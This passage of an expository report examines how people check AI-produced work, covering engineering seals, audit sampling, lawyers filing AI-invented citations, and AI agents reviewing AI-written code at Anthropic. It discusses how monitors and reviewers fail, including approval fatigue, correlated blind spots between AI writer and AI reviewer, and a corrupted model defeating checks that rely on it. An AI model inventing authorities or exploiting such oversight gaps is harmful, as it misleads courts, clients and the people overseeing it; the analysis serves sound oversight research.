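None of the five requires proof that reviewers catch errors. The closest is the requirement that reviewers have actual influence, which is easy to mistake for such proof. If the water company's clerk reversed one in five decisions at random, the company could show a court a long list of changed outcomes. The decisions would be no better than before, and the list wouldn't show that the clerk had broken the ICO's requirement to consider the relevant data.

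A good reviewer could also reverse no decisions. If 1 decision in 200 is faulty, a batch of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing no faults. A clerk who checked all 100 perfectly would then have no reason to change any. For this clerk, a note of what they looked at would be better evidence of real review than the number of decisions they reversed. That is a good reason for the ICO to ask for records, as long as someone occasionally compares them with the files.

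The tests cover a reviewer's evidence, skill and authority fairly well, but they barely address time. The AI Act's reference to "support" might include it. The ICO noticed that employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying on scores when there were many applications, but its five criteria don't mention workload. A manager with 900 red candidates and a seven-hour day has 28 seconds for each, however much training and authority they have.

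## What must lawyers, engineers and auditors do before signing AI-produced work?

An engineer who put a professional seal on the water company's pump report would have to follow the profession's rules. Engineers, auditors and lawyers have always signed work that trainees, assistants and outside specialists produced, so each profession had to decide what a signature requires, long before AI could draft anything. Engineers must direct the work while it is under way, whereas auditors may use finished work if they assess the people who did it and redo part of it. Lawyers must check everything they submit to a court, no matter who wrote it.

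### Engineers and "responsible charge"

American states license engineers, who put a personal seal on drawings and reports. Under an Alabama law quoted by the law firm Baker Donelson, an engineer who seals and signs a document certifies that they are competent in its subject and responsible for it. State rules also require that the engineer had "responsible charge" of the work, meaning they directed and controlled it.

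Plan stamping means sealing plans without having directed or controlled their preparation. Suppose an unlicensed firm designs a footbridge and pays an engineer to glance at the drawings and seal them. The engineer has broken the rules even if the bridge is safe. PDHonline, a course provider for engineers, lists engineers sealing work they did not supervise among the most common violations that state boards report. If Daniel had been an engineer sealing the water company's report, the board could have disciplined him even though the report was correct.

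States differ in how much control they require engineers to have over the work. Georgia requires an engineer to interact daily with any unlicensed person who prepares the plans. The Alabama Administrative Code requires the engineer to have made the decisions on technical matters, and the *Standards of Responsible Charge for Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors* in the Administrative Rules of Montana also require the engineer to make engineering decisions personally. New Mexico's law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, puts more weight on the result, because the engineer's control is meant to ensure that a licensed person has "critically examined" the work.

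Before North Carolina loosened its rule in May 2024, an engineer could be in responsible charge only of an employee's work, according to NC Construction News' *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise "Responsible charge" have changed*. NCBELS, the state's licensing board, explains in its *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024) that the new version drops the word "employee" but still requires "direct control and personal supervision". Under this requirement, according to training slides from NCDOT, the state's transport department, the engineer must have the authority to change or reject the work while it is in progress and must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

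That last requirement would be a good test for an engineer sealing an AI-generated design. An engineer who can't say why a beam is 400 mm deep probably didn't control the decision. Other parts of the rules fit AI badly. Georgia allows an engineer to seal only plans prepared by the engineer or the engineer's employee, and an AI system is neither. The engineer would have to claim to have prepared the plans personally, using AI as a tool, which is hard to believe if the engineer typed one paragraph and received 40 drawings.

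An engineer who arrives after the work is finished may still be able to seal it, but doing so takes a lot of work. Florida requires engineers who take over another engineer's sealed plans to be able to show that they have recreated all the work behind the plans, including the calculations, research and site visits, though they don't have to redraw the plans.

### What the engineers' ethics board said about AI

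The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a board that interprets its code of ethics. The board dates from 1954 and had published nearly 650 cases by 2021 (NSPE, *New Ethics Case Studies Published*). It can't revoke licences. In a 1990 case, it decided that engineers could seal documents made with computer-aided design if they, or people under their direction and control, had prepared them. In 1998 it considered a CD-ROM whose advertisement told engineers who had never designed a highway to click on "Highways". The board held that it was unethical for engineers without any relevant experience to use it to offer design services.

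The board addressed engineers' use of AI in Case 24-2, published as NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An experienced environmental engineer, whose mentor had just retired, used AI to draft a client's report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that dimensions in the plans didn't line up and that safety features required by local regulations were missing.

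The board found that the engineer had kept the report under "direction and control" by checking it thoroughly, but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and leaving out technical citations. It also found that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the plans and had acted unethically by sealing them.

The board left unclear whether the plans would have been acceptable if the engineer had reviewed them as carefully as the report. NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement "from conception to completion" and excludes people who only review documents after someone else has prepared them, which suggests that careful review would not have been enough. But the board accepted the report because the engineer had reviewed it carefully, which suggests that the same review might have been enough for the plans. Up to the point of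 checking, the engineer had treated both in much the same way, gathering the client's information, entering it into the software and then reviewing the output.

The board compared the AI system to an engineering intern. It said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints before the work starts, challenge the recommendations, understand the results and accept them only when satisfied. The advice is sensible, but an intern can usually explain why a dimension changed, while an AI system's explanation may have little to do with how it produced the drawing.

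The board was also inconsistent about whether engineers should tell clients about AI use. It said in its discussion that the engineer should have disclosed the AI system because it had shaped the documents so much, but it concluded that engineers have no duty to disclose AI use unless their contract requires it.

NSPE argues in *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) that anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI that directly affects public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers.

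### Auditors and other people's work

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Many companies also employ internal auditors, who may have already tested the same records. International Standard on Auditing 610 explains when the outside auditor can use their work:

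1. The auditor assesses whether the internal auditors are competent, whether their position in the company lets them be objective, and whether they work systematically, with quality control. If they fail on any of these, the auditor can't use their work.
2. The auditor decides how much of it to use. The more judgement a task involves and the higher the risk of misstatement, the more the auditor must do directly.
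3. The auditor tests the work, which must include reperforming some of it. The auditor doesn't have to redo something in every area.

The equivalent US standard, AS 2605 from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), also requires the outside auditor to assess the internal auditors' competence and objectivity and then test some of their work. The outside auditor can examine transactions the internal auditors looked at, or similar ones they didn't, and compare the results. Under both standards, the outside auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion.

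These rules allow sampling because an audit is meant to find errors large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole. Suppose the internal auditors matched 1,000 invoices to deliveries. If the outside auditor redoes 60 of those matches, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes, the outside auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the 1,000 are wrong. The sample would probably miss a single wrong match, but that rarely matters unless the invoice is enormous, and auditors usually examine the largest items individually.

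Both standards were designed for people, so an AI tool that an audit firm uses counts as one of the firm's own resources. The firm has to vet the tool, and its staff have to review the results. But the standards' questions about competence and objectivity are also useful for an AI system. Its competence is the error rate of the model version in use on the kind of task at hand, and for many tasks nobody has measured that. Its objectivity depends partly on who wrote the prompt. If the water company's finance department had asked for "the case for delaying the new station", the report would have been about as objective as one from an internal auditor who reports to the manager under investigation.

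Audit regulators have so far paid more attention to how firms manage AI than to how often their staff catch its errors. In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits, together with a review of how the six largest firms approve new automated tools. The review found that the firms weren't formally measuring how these tools affected audit quality, so they had little evidence on whether auditors found more or fewer misstatements when using them.

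In the US, PCAOB amendments on technology-assisted analysis apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses software to pick out unusual transactions must consider whether these point to misstatements, weak controls or risks the auditor had overlooked, so it is not enough to run the software and file the results. The requirement does less to address transactions the software missed.

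### Lawyers and the duty to verify

The American Bar Association, the largest association of US lawyers, said in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do. They must verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-data company, points out that the opinion doesn't quantify how much verification is needed. Managers at law firms must also set clear policies on AI use and make sure their staff follow professional rules.

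The opinion lets lawyers sample in some cases. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate. The opinion doesn't specify how large the smaller set should be, and a small test can miss errors. If a tool got one summary in 20 wrong, a test on 30 contracts would still find no errors about 21% of the time, and the lawyer might then rely on about 15 wrong summaries in a batch of 300.

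The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before submitting anything to a court, lawyers must review the AI system's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to mention controlling authority (law the court has to follow).

A year later, the leading English ruling, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), dealt with two cases in which lawyers had relied on invented authorities. The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments. This duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, and is no different from the duty to check a trainee's work.

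In the first case, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim for temporary housing. One had the reference number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates, so someone who checked only that the number existed would have passed it. The council's lawyers discovered the problem when they looked for the cases and could not find them. The barrister denied using AI to research the claim, though she later accepted that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were.

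The law centre that had instructed the barrister had a chance to correct the errors. After two letters from the council, the barrister drafted a reply that called the errors "cosmetic" and asked the centre to review it. The supervising solicitor answered, "You can send it, but change 'me' to 'we'", and asked for a similar change to "I". The centre had never routinely checked barristers' citations, because it hadn't occurred to anyone there that a barrister might cite cases that didn't exist.

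A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each and required a referral to their regulators. Sharp found that the paralegal who had sent the email was not at fault "in any way", because she had passed everything to her supervisors and followed their instructions. The court also said that in future cases it might ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had done enough to prevent misuse of AI.

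In the second case, 18 of the 45 authorities cited to the court didn't exist. The solicitor had taken the research from his client, who had used AI tools, and hadn't checked it. According to Burges Salmon, a law firm, the court referred him to his regulator but found that his conduct didn't meet the threshold for contempt proceedings.

### The lawyer who filed the wrong draft

*JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC*, an August 2026 case in Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, shows how a lawyer can check an AI draft and still file its errors. The lawyer had petitioned the court to review a lower court's order. The petition cited a non-existent Fourth District decision and real cases that didn't support its argument.

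The lawyer said that he normally has AI software research and write the first draft, then checks every citation and revises the text. He said that he had done this here and removed all the false citations, but had made his final edits to the wrong version and filed the AI system's original draft. He promised to confirm in future that he was filing the right version.

The court held that this did not excuse his failure to verify the citations in the document he filed, and referred him to the Florida Bar. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, a British public-sector risk specialist argues that the real failure was in version control, and recommends tying each approval to a specific version so that any substitution is visible. A computer can do this easily by computing a digital fingerprint of the approved file and refusing to send any file with a different one.

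The lawyer gave the court the draft that he said he had meant to file, and the judges found that it also failed to mention the controlling law, so version control wouldn't have saved the petition. Florida courts had held since at least 1979 that they had no jurisdiction to review this kind of order, and the judges listed half a dozen later decisions to the same effect. They considered the omission a breach of the duty of competence. Even if the lawyer's account is true, and he carefully checked every citation in the draft, he checked only what the AI system had written. He would have had to do some research himself to find what it had left out.

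Hopkins also describes AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had never worked on them. Checking the transcripts alone would have been little use. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted her. Anyone who skipped checking because the transcripts were certified would have relied on a false signature.

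Florida had tightened its rules a few months earlier. Since 28 May 2026, under the Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a court filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) reports that the new rule replaced a patchwork of local orders requiring lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. The new rule is better because it concerns the accuracy of the filing and applies however the lawyer wrote it. But it covers only the cited authorities, so the revised draft in *JMOR* might have satisfied it.

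### Counting the invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used list of these cases, which covers decisions from dozens of countries. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the list includes only cases where a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore leaves out invented citations that no court noticed.

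Most of the people responsible aren't lawyers. When Vaquill AI counted the 1,492 US entries in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

British counts are much smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in late October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 judgments in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI. Not all concerned citations. In one, a police officer had asked Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into a victim statement that would make a judge "weep".

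The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter, though that figure will probably rise as people report older decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

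He may well be right about invented cases, but this doesn't mean lawyers are checking more carefully. If AI systems invent fewer citations, fewer will reach the courts even if nobody checks. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client. Those are much less likely to appear on a list like Charlotin's, because they contain no fake case for a judge to notice.

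### Which rules suit AI-produced work?

The table sets out the main differences.

| | Engineers | Auditors | Lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When must the signer get involved? | While the work is under way | Can begin after others have finished | Before filing |
| How much must the signer redo? | No set amount, but the signer must control the decisions. In Florida, an engineer who takes over another's plans must recreate all the work | Part of it, and more where risk or judgement is high | Look up every authority and do enough research to know the controlling law |
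| Can the signer check a sample? | Sampling can't replace control of the work | Yes | Not for authorities in a court filing, but sometimes for other tasks |
| Who is punished? | The engineer who sealed the plans | The audit firm, the partner in charge or both | The lawyer who signed, and sometimes a supervisor or firm |

The auditors' rules transfer best to most AI-produced work. Like auditors, reviewers of AI output usually start with a finished piece of work that someone else produced, and the rules give them a way to decide how much of it to redo. Maria did roughly what the rules require when she recalculated two of the six pumps. Had the water company followed them, it would also have spent more time on the parts of the report that relied on judgement, such as how long the station could last, than on the price of inspections.

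Checking only a sample works less well when one rare fault can do great harm. If a brief contains 30 citations and one is invented, a lawyer who looks up ten at random will miss it two times out of three. Courts punish single mistakes of this kind. *Self-Represented Plaintiff Files Lawsuit, Court Spots AI-Hallucinated Citations* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) describes a Florida appeal court questioning a lawyer over one apparently invented case and two misquoted ones. The *JMOR* judges followed that court's ruling as precedent when they referred a lawyer to the Bar. For claims like these, the lawyers' rule of checking every one is better, and it is practical because each check is short.

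The engineers' approach guards against omissions better than the lawyers' rules do. An engineer who sets the terms of the work at the start can prevent some omissions. Maria could have told the AI system to use at least 12 months of pump logs, to state the dates it used and to consider flooding. She would then have had a list to check the report against. But an AI system makes hundreds of choices between the prompt and the finished drawing, and no engineer directs them as they happen. If boards let engineers count a prompt as direction and control, responsible charge could become as nominal as the plan stamping it was meant to prevent.

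The three professions also differ in what triggers punishment. An engineering board can discipline someone for sealing sound plans without having controlled the work. Audit inspectors can criticise an audit whose files don't show enough testing, even if the accounts were right. Lawyers mostly get into trouble only after someone finds a fault in a filing, so a lawyer who never checks the AI system's work can go unpunished as long as it happens to be right.

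When courts fine lawyers, the amounts are often small. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. It found a professional sanction in 116. Suppose a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs eight hours to check the citations in a brief, so the check takes $2,400 worth of time. If the lawyer cared only about a $3,000 fine, checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught with an invented case were above 80%. Damage to a lawyer's reputation and the risk of losing the right to practise are much stronger reasons to check, but neither applies to people representing themselves, who account for most of the US cases.

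## Can AI-written code still be reviewed, and can another AI do it?

Most programmers don't need a licence or a professional seal. Their usual safeguard is code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the main code. AI systems now write code much faster than colleagues can read it. Anthropic disclosed in a US securities filing that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). In the third quarter, the average engineer there contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

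### Who reads the code

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. Reading 30,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, a day's work for more than 700 people.

The company has handed most of this reading to AI in stages. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a tool that sends a team of AI agents to look for bugs in each pull request. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The higher figure presumably includes the agents' comments, so it doesn't show that people were reading more. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the agents' findings as incorrect, which suggests few false alarms but doesn't show how many bugs the agents missed. In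 one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they wouldn't have noticed the problem. At that stage, only a person could approve a change.

By October, the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a process in which some changes needed no human approval:

1. Claude tests its own work, and a second agent with a fresh context reads the change.
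2. Once the change becomes a pull request, automated tests run and more agents look for bugs and security problems. An unresolved finding blocks the change.
3. A classifier decides, according to the risk, whether nobody, one person or two people must approve. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. Anthropic's staff use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly undo a change that causes trouble.

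The team wants most changes to involve no more than one person, who can be the author. AI reviewers can be more persistent than people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

Between June and September, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by over 40%. This is encouraging, but a team can undo a faulty change only if it notices the fault, and a security hole may stay hidden for months. Better models could explain the fall just as well as better review.

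In November, Anthropic began testing Claude Ship, whose agents review, fix and approve other companies' pull requests under a policy (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*). Salesforce describes autonomous tools that write code, review it and drive its release, and reports fewer incidents and bugs since it standardised on Claude Code.

Human review wasn't always thorough to begin with. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 accepted pull requests and found that 62% of approvals included no text. In the same repositories, these silent approvals were 8.5 percentage points more common than in early 2022. Reviewsaur sells review tools, so it benefits if people think review is going badly. A silent approval also isn't necessarily careless, because someone who reads a sound change closely may have nothing to add. The 509 approvals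 that arrived faster than anyone could have read the code are harder to excuse.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

Coding agents also ask their users for permission to run commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful user might approve about as many.

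Anthropic paid for a study of whether 1,053 professional testers would notice harmful requests. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, whereas an AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with approval fatigue.

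The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier. It didn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study, but at one customer only about 10% of sessions included a blocked command, so the classifier doesn't just block everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

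Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to build and 20% of those about how to build it. They therefore have a reasonable chance of noticing that an agent is about to build the wrong thing, but much less chance of noticing flaws in how it was built.

### Four shortcuts

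For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they handle this. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. All the developers used coding agents at least weekly, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more.

The developers did much of their supervision before the agent wrote anything. They set limits on what it could do, agreed on a plan with it and broke large jobs into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards they reviewed the code, which they found hard because they hadn't written it. If they asked for a correction, they had to reread the code in case the agent had changed something else.

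To save time, many of them relied on four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, lists of functions or diagrams instead of reading the code.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. The participant reviewed every line and thought "they looked legit". That review took effort, but it probably couldn't have caught a mistake that only an experienced Go programmer would recognise. Another participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

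Some developers took shortcuts, but one read and approved every line because colleagues on a larger system depended on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Developers were more relaxed about prototypes, where a fault would do little harm.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read, but their interviews can't measure how many faults get through as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers they interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Someone who supervises an agent for a whole day's work has more to review and may rely on the shortcuts more.

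### Why reading the code may not be enough

Even a developer with plenty of time may struggle to review AI-written code. In a May 2026 blog post, *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis points out that programmers working without AI get stuck if they try to change unfamiliar code without understanding it. But a reviewer who doesn't understand an AI-written change can still approve it if it has passed its tests, and may not realise that anything is missing.

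People are poor at noticing such gaps. Spinellis cites experiments in which students thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did. He suspects the same happens with algorithms and software designs, and that junior programmers are most at risk because judging code takes the same skills as writing it.

Spinellis also argues that faults in AI-written code are harder to see. A tired or confused programmer often makes a mistake that another person can spot, but a language model produces code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. This is a reasonable inference from psychology and from how the models work, but Spinellis doesn't cite an experiment that compares how often reviewers catch faults in human and AI code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) offers some related evidence from a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues, in which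 participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think their code was secure.

### Checking specifications, tests and interfaces

If nobody can read all the code, people can instead check its specification, tests and interfaces, which are usually much shorter. A specification describes what a program should do, a test compares its output with the right answer in a particular case, and an interface sets out what one part of a program accepts and returns. One developer in the interviews thought that, with a complete specification and good enough tests, people could treat the code as "a complete black box".

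Suppose the water company asks an agent for a program that calculates a pump's yearly failure rate from its log. A correct program multiplies the number of failures by 12 and divides by the number of months in the log. A faulty one returns the number of failures. If the only test uses a log with 12 failures in 12 months and expects 12, both programs pass. A second test, with 12 failures in eight months, would reveal the fault, because the correct program returns 18 and the faulty one still returns 12.

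Maria might think of that test because she knows that some logs are incomplete. If the agent assumed that every log covers a year, it could easily write a faulty program and a test that makes the same assumption. Checking the interface wouldn't help either, because both programs take a log and return a number.

The fault could also be in the specification. If it defined the yearly rate as the number of failures in the log, the faulty program would meet the specification, and even a proof checker would accept a proof that it did.

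Tests also tend to check that a program does what it should, but they rarely check that it does nothing else. A program that calculated the right rate and also sent the company's logs to a stranger would pass every test of the rate. A reviewer reading the code, or a security tool that looks for such behavior, might notice the extra step.

Reading code also helps a team understand its own software, as Wang acknowledges. According to InfoQ, Anthropic claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the Claude Code codebase. This was probably true of many large programs before AI, but different people usually understood different parts. If a part fails in a way the agents can't fix, and no one has read it, nobody can say from memory what it does.

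### The coincident-failure formula

An AI reviewer can read all the code, but it may overlook the same things as the AI writer. Ghanem, a security researcher at Keele University, uses a formula to measure how much this matters. It builds on work Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published in 1985 on how often separately written programs fail together.

Let *b* be the chance that the writer makes an error on a particular task, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it. Both vary by task. If the writer and reviewer make mistakes independently on any given task, an error escapes with probability *b* × *t*. The overall escape rate is the average of this product over all tasks, written E[*bt*].

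The covariance of *b* and *t* measures whether they tend to be high on the same tasks. By definition, it is the average of (*b* − E[*b*]) × (*t* − E[*t*]). Multiplying out the brackets and averaging gives

Cov(*b*, *t*) = E[*bt*] − E[*b*] × E[*t*],

and rearranging gives

E[*bt*] = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

So the escape rate is the average error rate times the average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two rates. Multiplying the two averages gives the escape rate only if the covariance is zero.

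Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard, with these rates:

| Tasks | Share of tasks | Writer errs | Reviewer misses an error | An error is made and escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Hard | 10% | 55% | 65% | 35.75% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% | 4.25% |

Multiplying the averages predicts that 10% × 20% = 2% of tasks will end with an undetected error. The true figure is 4.25%, and the covariance accounts for the other 2.25 points. In 1,000 tasks, the writer makes 100 errors, and about 43 go undetected instead of 20. About 36 of the 43 are in the 100 hard tasks.

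Ghanem proposes dividing the true escape rate by the predicted one. The ratio here is about 2.1, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the failures were unrelated. A company could overrate this reviewer by testing it on errors planted evenly across easy and hard tasks. It would measure a catch rate of 80%, but the reviewer catches only 57.5% of the writer's own errors, which are concentrated in the hard tasks.

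Adding a second reviewer with the same strengths and weaknesses would reduce the escape rate from 4.25% to about 2.4%, even if the two reviewers' misses were independent on any given task. A different reviewer that misses 40% of errors on every task, easy or hard, has twice the average miss rate of the first, but adding it as the second reviewer would reduce the escape rate to 1.7%. Even on its own, it would let through 4%, slightly less than the first reviewer. A company choosing an AI reviewer should therefore consider which tasks it fails on as well as how often it fails.

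### Do models make the same mistakes?

Human programmers make the same mistakes as one another, to some extent. In an experiment reported by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem argues that AI models have a further problem, because a model that reviews its own code tends to treat as normal the same faulty patterns it tends to produce. Models from different companies may also have this problem, since the companies train them on much of the same public code.

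Ghanem cites several studies that support this:

- In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, using 23 models. Many failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous.
- Nogueira and colleagues (2026) gave 224 problems to 12 models. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independence would predict.
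- Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself.

The two 2026 studies measured whether models write the same faults. A reviewer has to notice faults, which can be easier than avoiding them. A person who often mistypes a word can still spot the mistake when rereading, and Claude can find bugs in code that Claude wrote. Shared writing faults are therefore a reason to expect some correlation between the faults an AI writer makes and those an AI reviewer misses, but they don't show how strong it is. The finding that judges favour similar models is more relevant, though that isn't the same as missing a particular bug. Ghanem presents the effect across models that write, defend and test software as a hypothesis, and accepts that nobody has measured it yet.

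Human reviewers aren't automatically independent either. In Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053. The testers would have rejected about 16 of those 116 if their failures had been unrelated to the classifier's. They rejected only 6, so requiring their approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped just 6 more commands. Commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

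Ghanem expects a person and a model to have less in common than two models do, because people and models learn differently. Anchoring on the AI system's judgement can undo this advantage, so Ghanem wants reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's. This remedy has had mixed results in experiments.

### Different models, fixed tools and formal methods

If the problem is that the writer and reviewer fail on the same things, the reviewer only has to fail on different things and doesn't have to be a person. Ghanem considers three ways to arrange this.

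A company can use models from different developers. Ron and colleagues found that taking the majority answer of three AI-written programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, combining five programs gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or prompt. A different brand name is therefore weak evidence that two models fail independently. The company would have to measure how often they fail on the same cases, and measure again whenever either model changed.

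Fixed analysis tools apply the same rules every time and don't learn from examples. Some scan code for known kinds of fault, and others run the program with strange inputs to see whether it crashes. They don't depend on what a language model treats as normal, but they find only the faults their designers had in mind. None of them would flag the faulty pump program, because it runs without crashing and returns a sensible-looking number.

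Formal methods can prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Researchers have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof still depends on the specification and on assumptions about the hardware and the software that translates the code into machine instructions.

Together these methods can do a lot without people. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 security flaws that the organisers had planted, along with 18 previously unknown ones in real software. They produced acceptable fixes for 68% of the planted flaws they found.

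Ghanem goes too far in claiming that a reviewer from the same model family as the writer adds nothing to a company's ability to verify the code. In the worked example, the overlapping reviewer still caught 57.5% of the errors. A company would be foolish to give up that reviewer or to count on it to catch 80%.

### What Ghanem reserves for people

Even with these methods, Ghanem sees three jobs left for people. One is authority over the specification. Suppose Maria's team can't agree whether a pump that staff shut down as a precaution counts as having failed. A program could follow either rule correctly, so checking the code wouldn't settle this. An AI system could point out the ambiguity and suggest an answer, but Ghanem argues that the choice belongs to whoever the software is for.

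People also need to be able to stop the system from outside, because an attacker who has corrupted a model may have corrupted every check that relies on it. An automatic device can stop the system if it doesn't depend on the same model, but someone has to decide when it should act.

The remaining job is to take responsibility for the result. Ghanem bases this on current rules, which make people and organisations responsible for an AI system's risks, but accepts that a country could choose different rules.

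None of these jobs requires someone to approve every change. Ghanem would let an AI system merge low-risk code without human approval if fixed tests and a reviewer sufficiently different from the writer had checked it, and if the company could easily undo the change. A person would still have to approve changes to sensitive code, such as login code. The Claude Code team similarly matches human approval to risk. The main difference is that Ghanem would require the company to measure how often the writer and reviewer fail together, whereas the Claude Code team tracks how often it has to undo changes and how many incidents occur, which covers only the faults that somebody eventually found.

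## How can an outsider test whether human oversight has content?

When a bank or a government department says that a person checks its AI system's decisions, regulators, customers and journalists usually can't watch the checking and have to judge it from records. The easiest record to produce is the override rate, because a computer can log every override. The rate is not a reliable sign of how well the person is checking, even though zero looks bad and 5% looks healthy.

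Two hypothetical clerks each review 10,000 decisions, of which 400 (4%) are faulty. The careful clerk catches 75% of the faulty decisions and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones, so he rejects 300 faulty decisions and 192 sound ones, an override rate of about 4.9%. The careless clerk rejects 5% of the decisions at random, which comes to 20 faulty ones and 480 sound ones. The override rates are nearly the same, so an outsider who saw only those rates could not tell which clerk was careful. But about 1.05% of the decisions the careful clerk approves are faulty, compared with 4% for the careless clerk, the same share as before the review.

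An outsider can't tell the two clerks apart by policies, training certificates or signatures, because both could have all of them. The outsider has to find out which decisions each clerk rejected and whether the clerk was right to reject them.

### Overrides and the measured error rate

The quickest improvement is to re-examine a random sample of the rejections. About 30 of 50 rejections by the careful clerk should turn out to be justified, compared with about 2 of 50 by the careless clerk. At 12 minutes per rejection, each sample of 50 takes ten hours to check.

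It doesn't show how many faults got through. A clerk who rejected only the four most glaring faults in 10,000 decisions would have a perfect record on rejections. To estimate the catch rate, the outsider also needs the AI system's error rate, which competent people can measure by redoing a random sample of its work. The catch rate is then

*c* = *r* × *j* / *p*,

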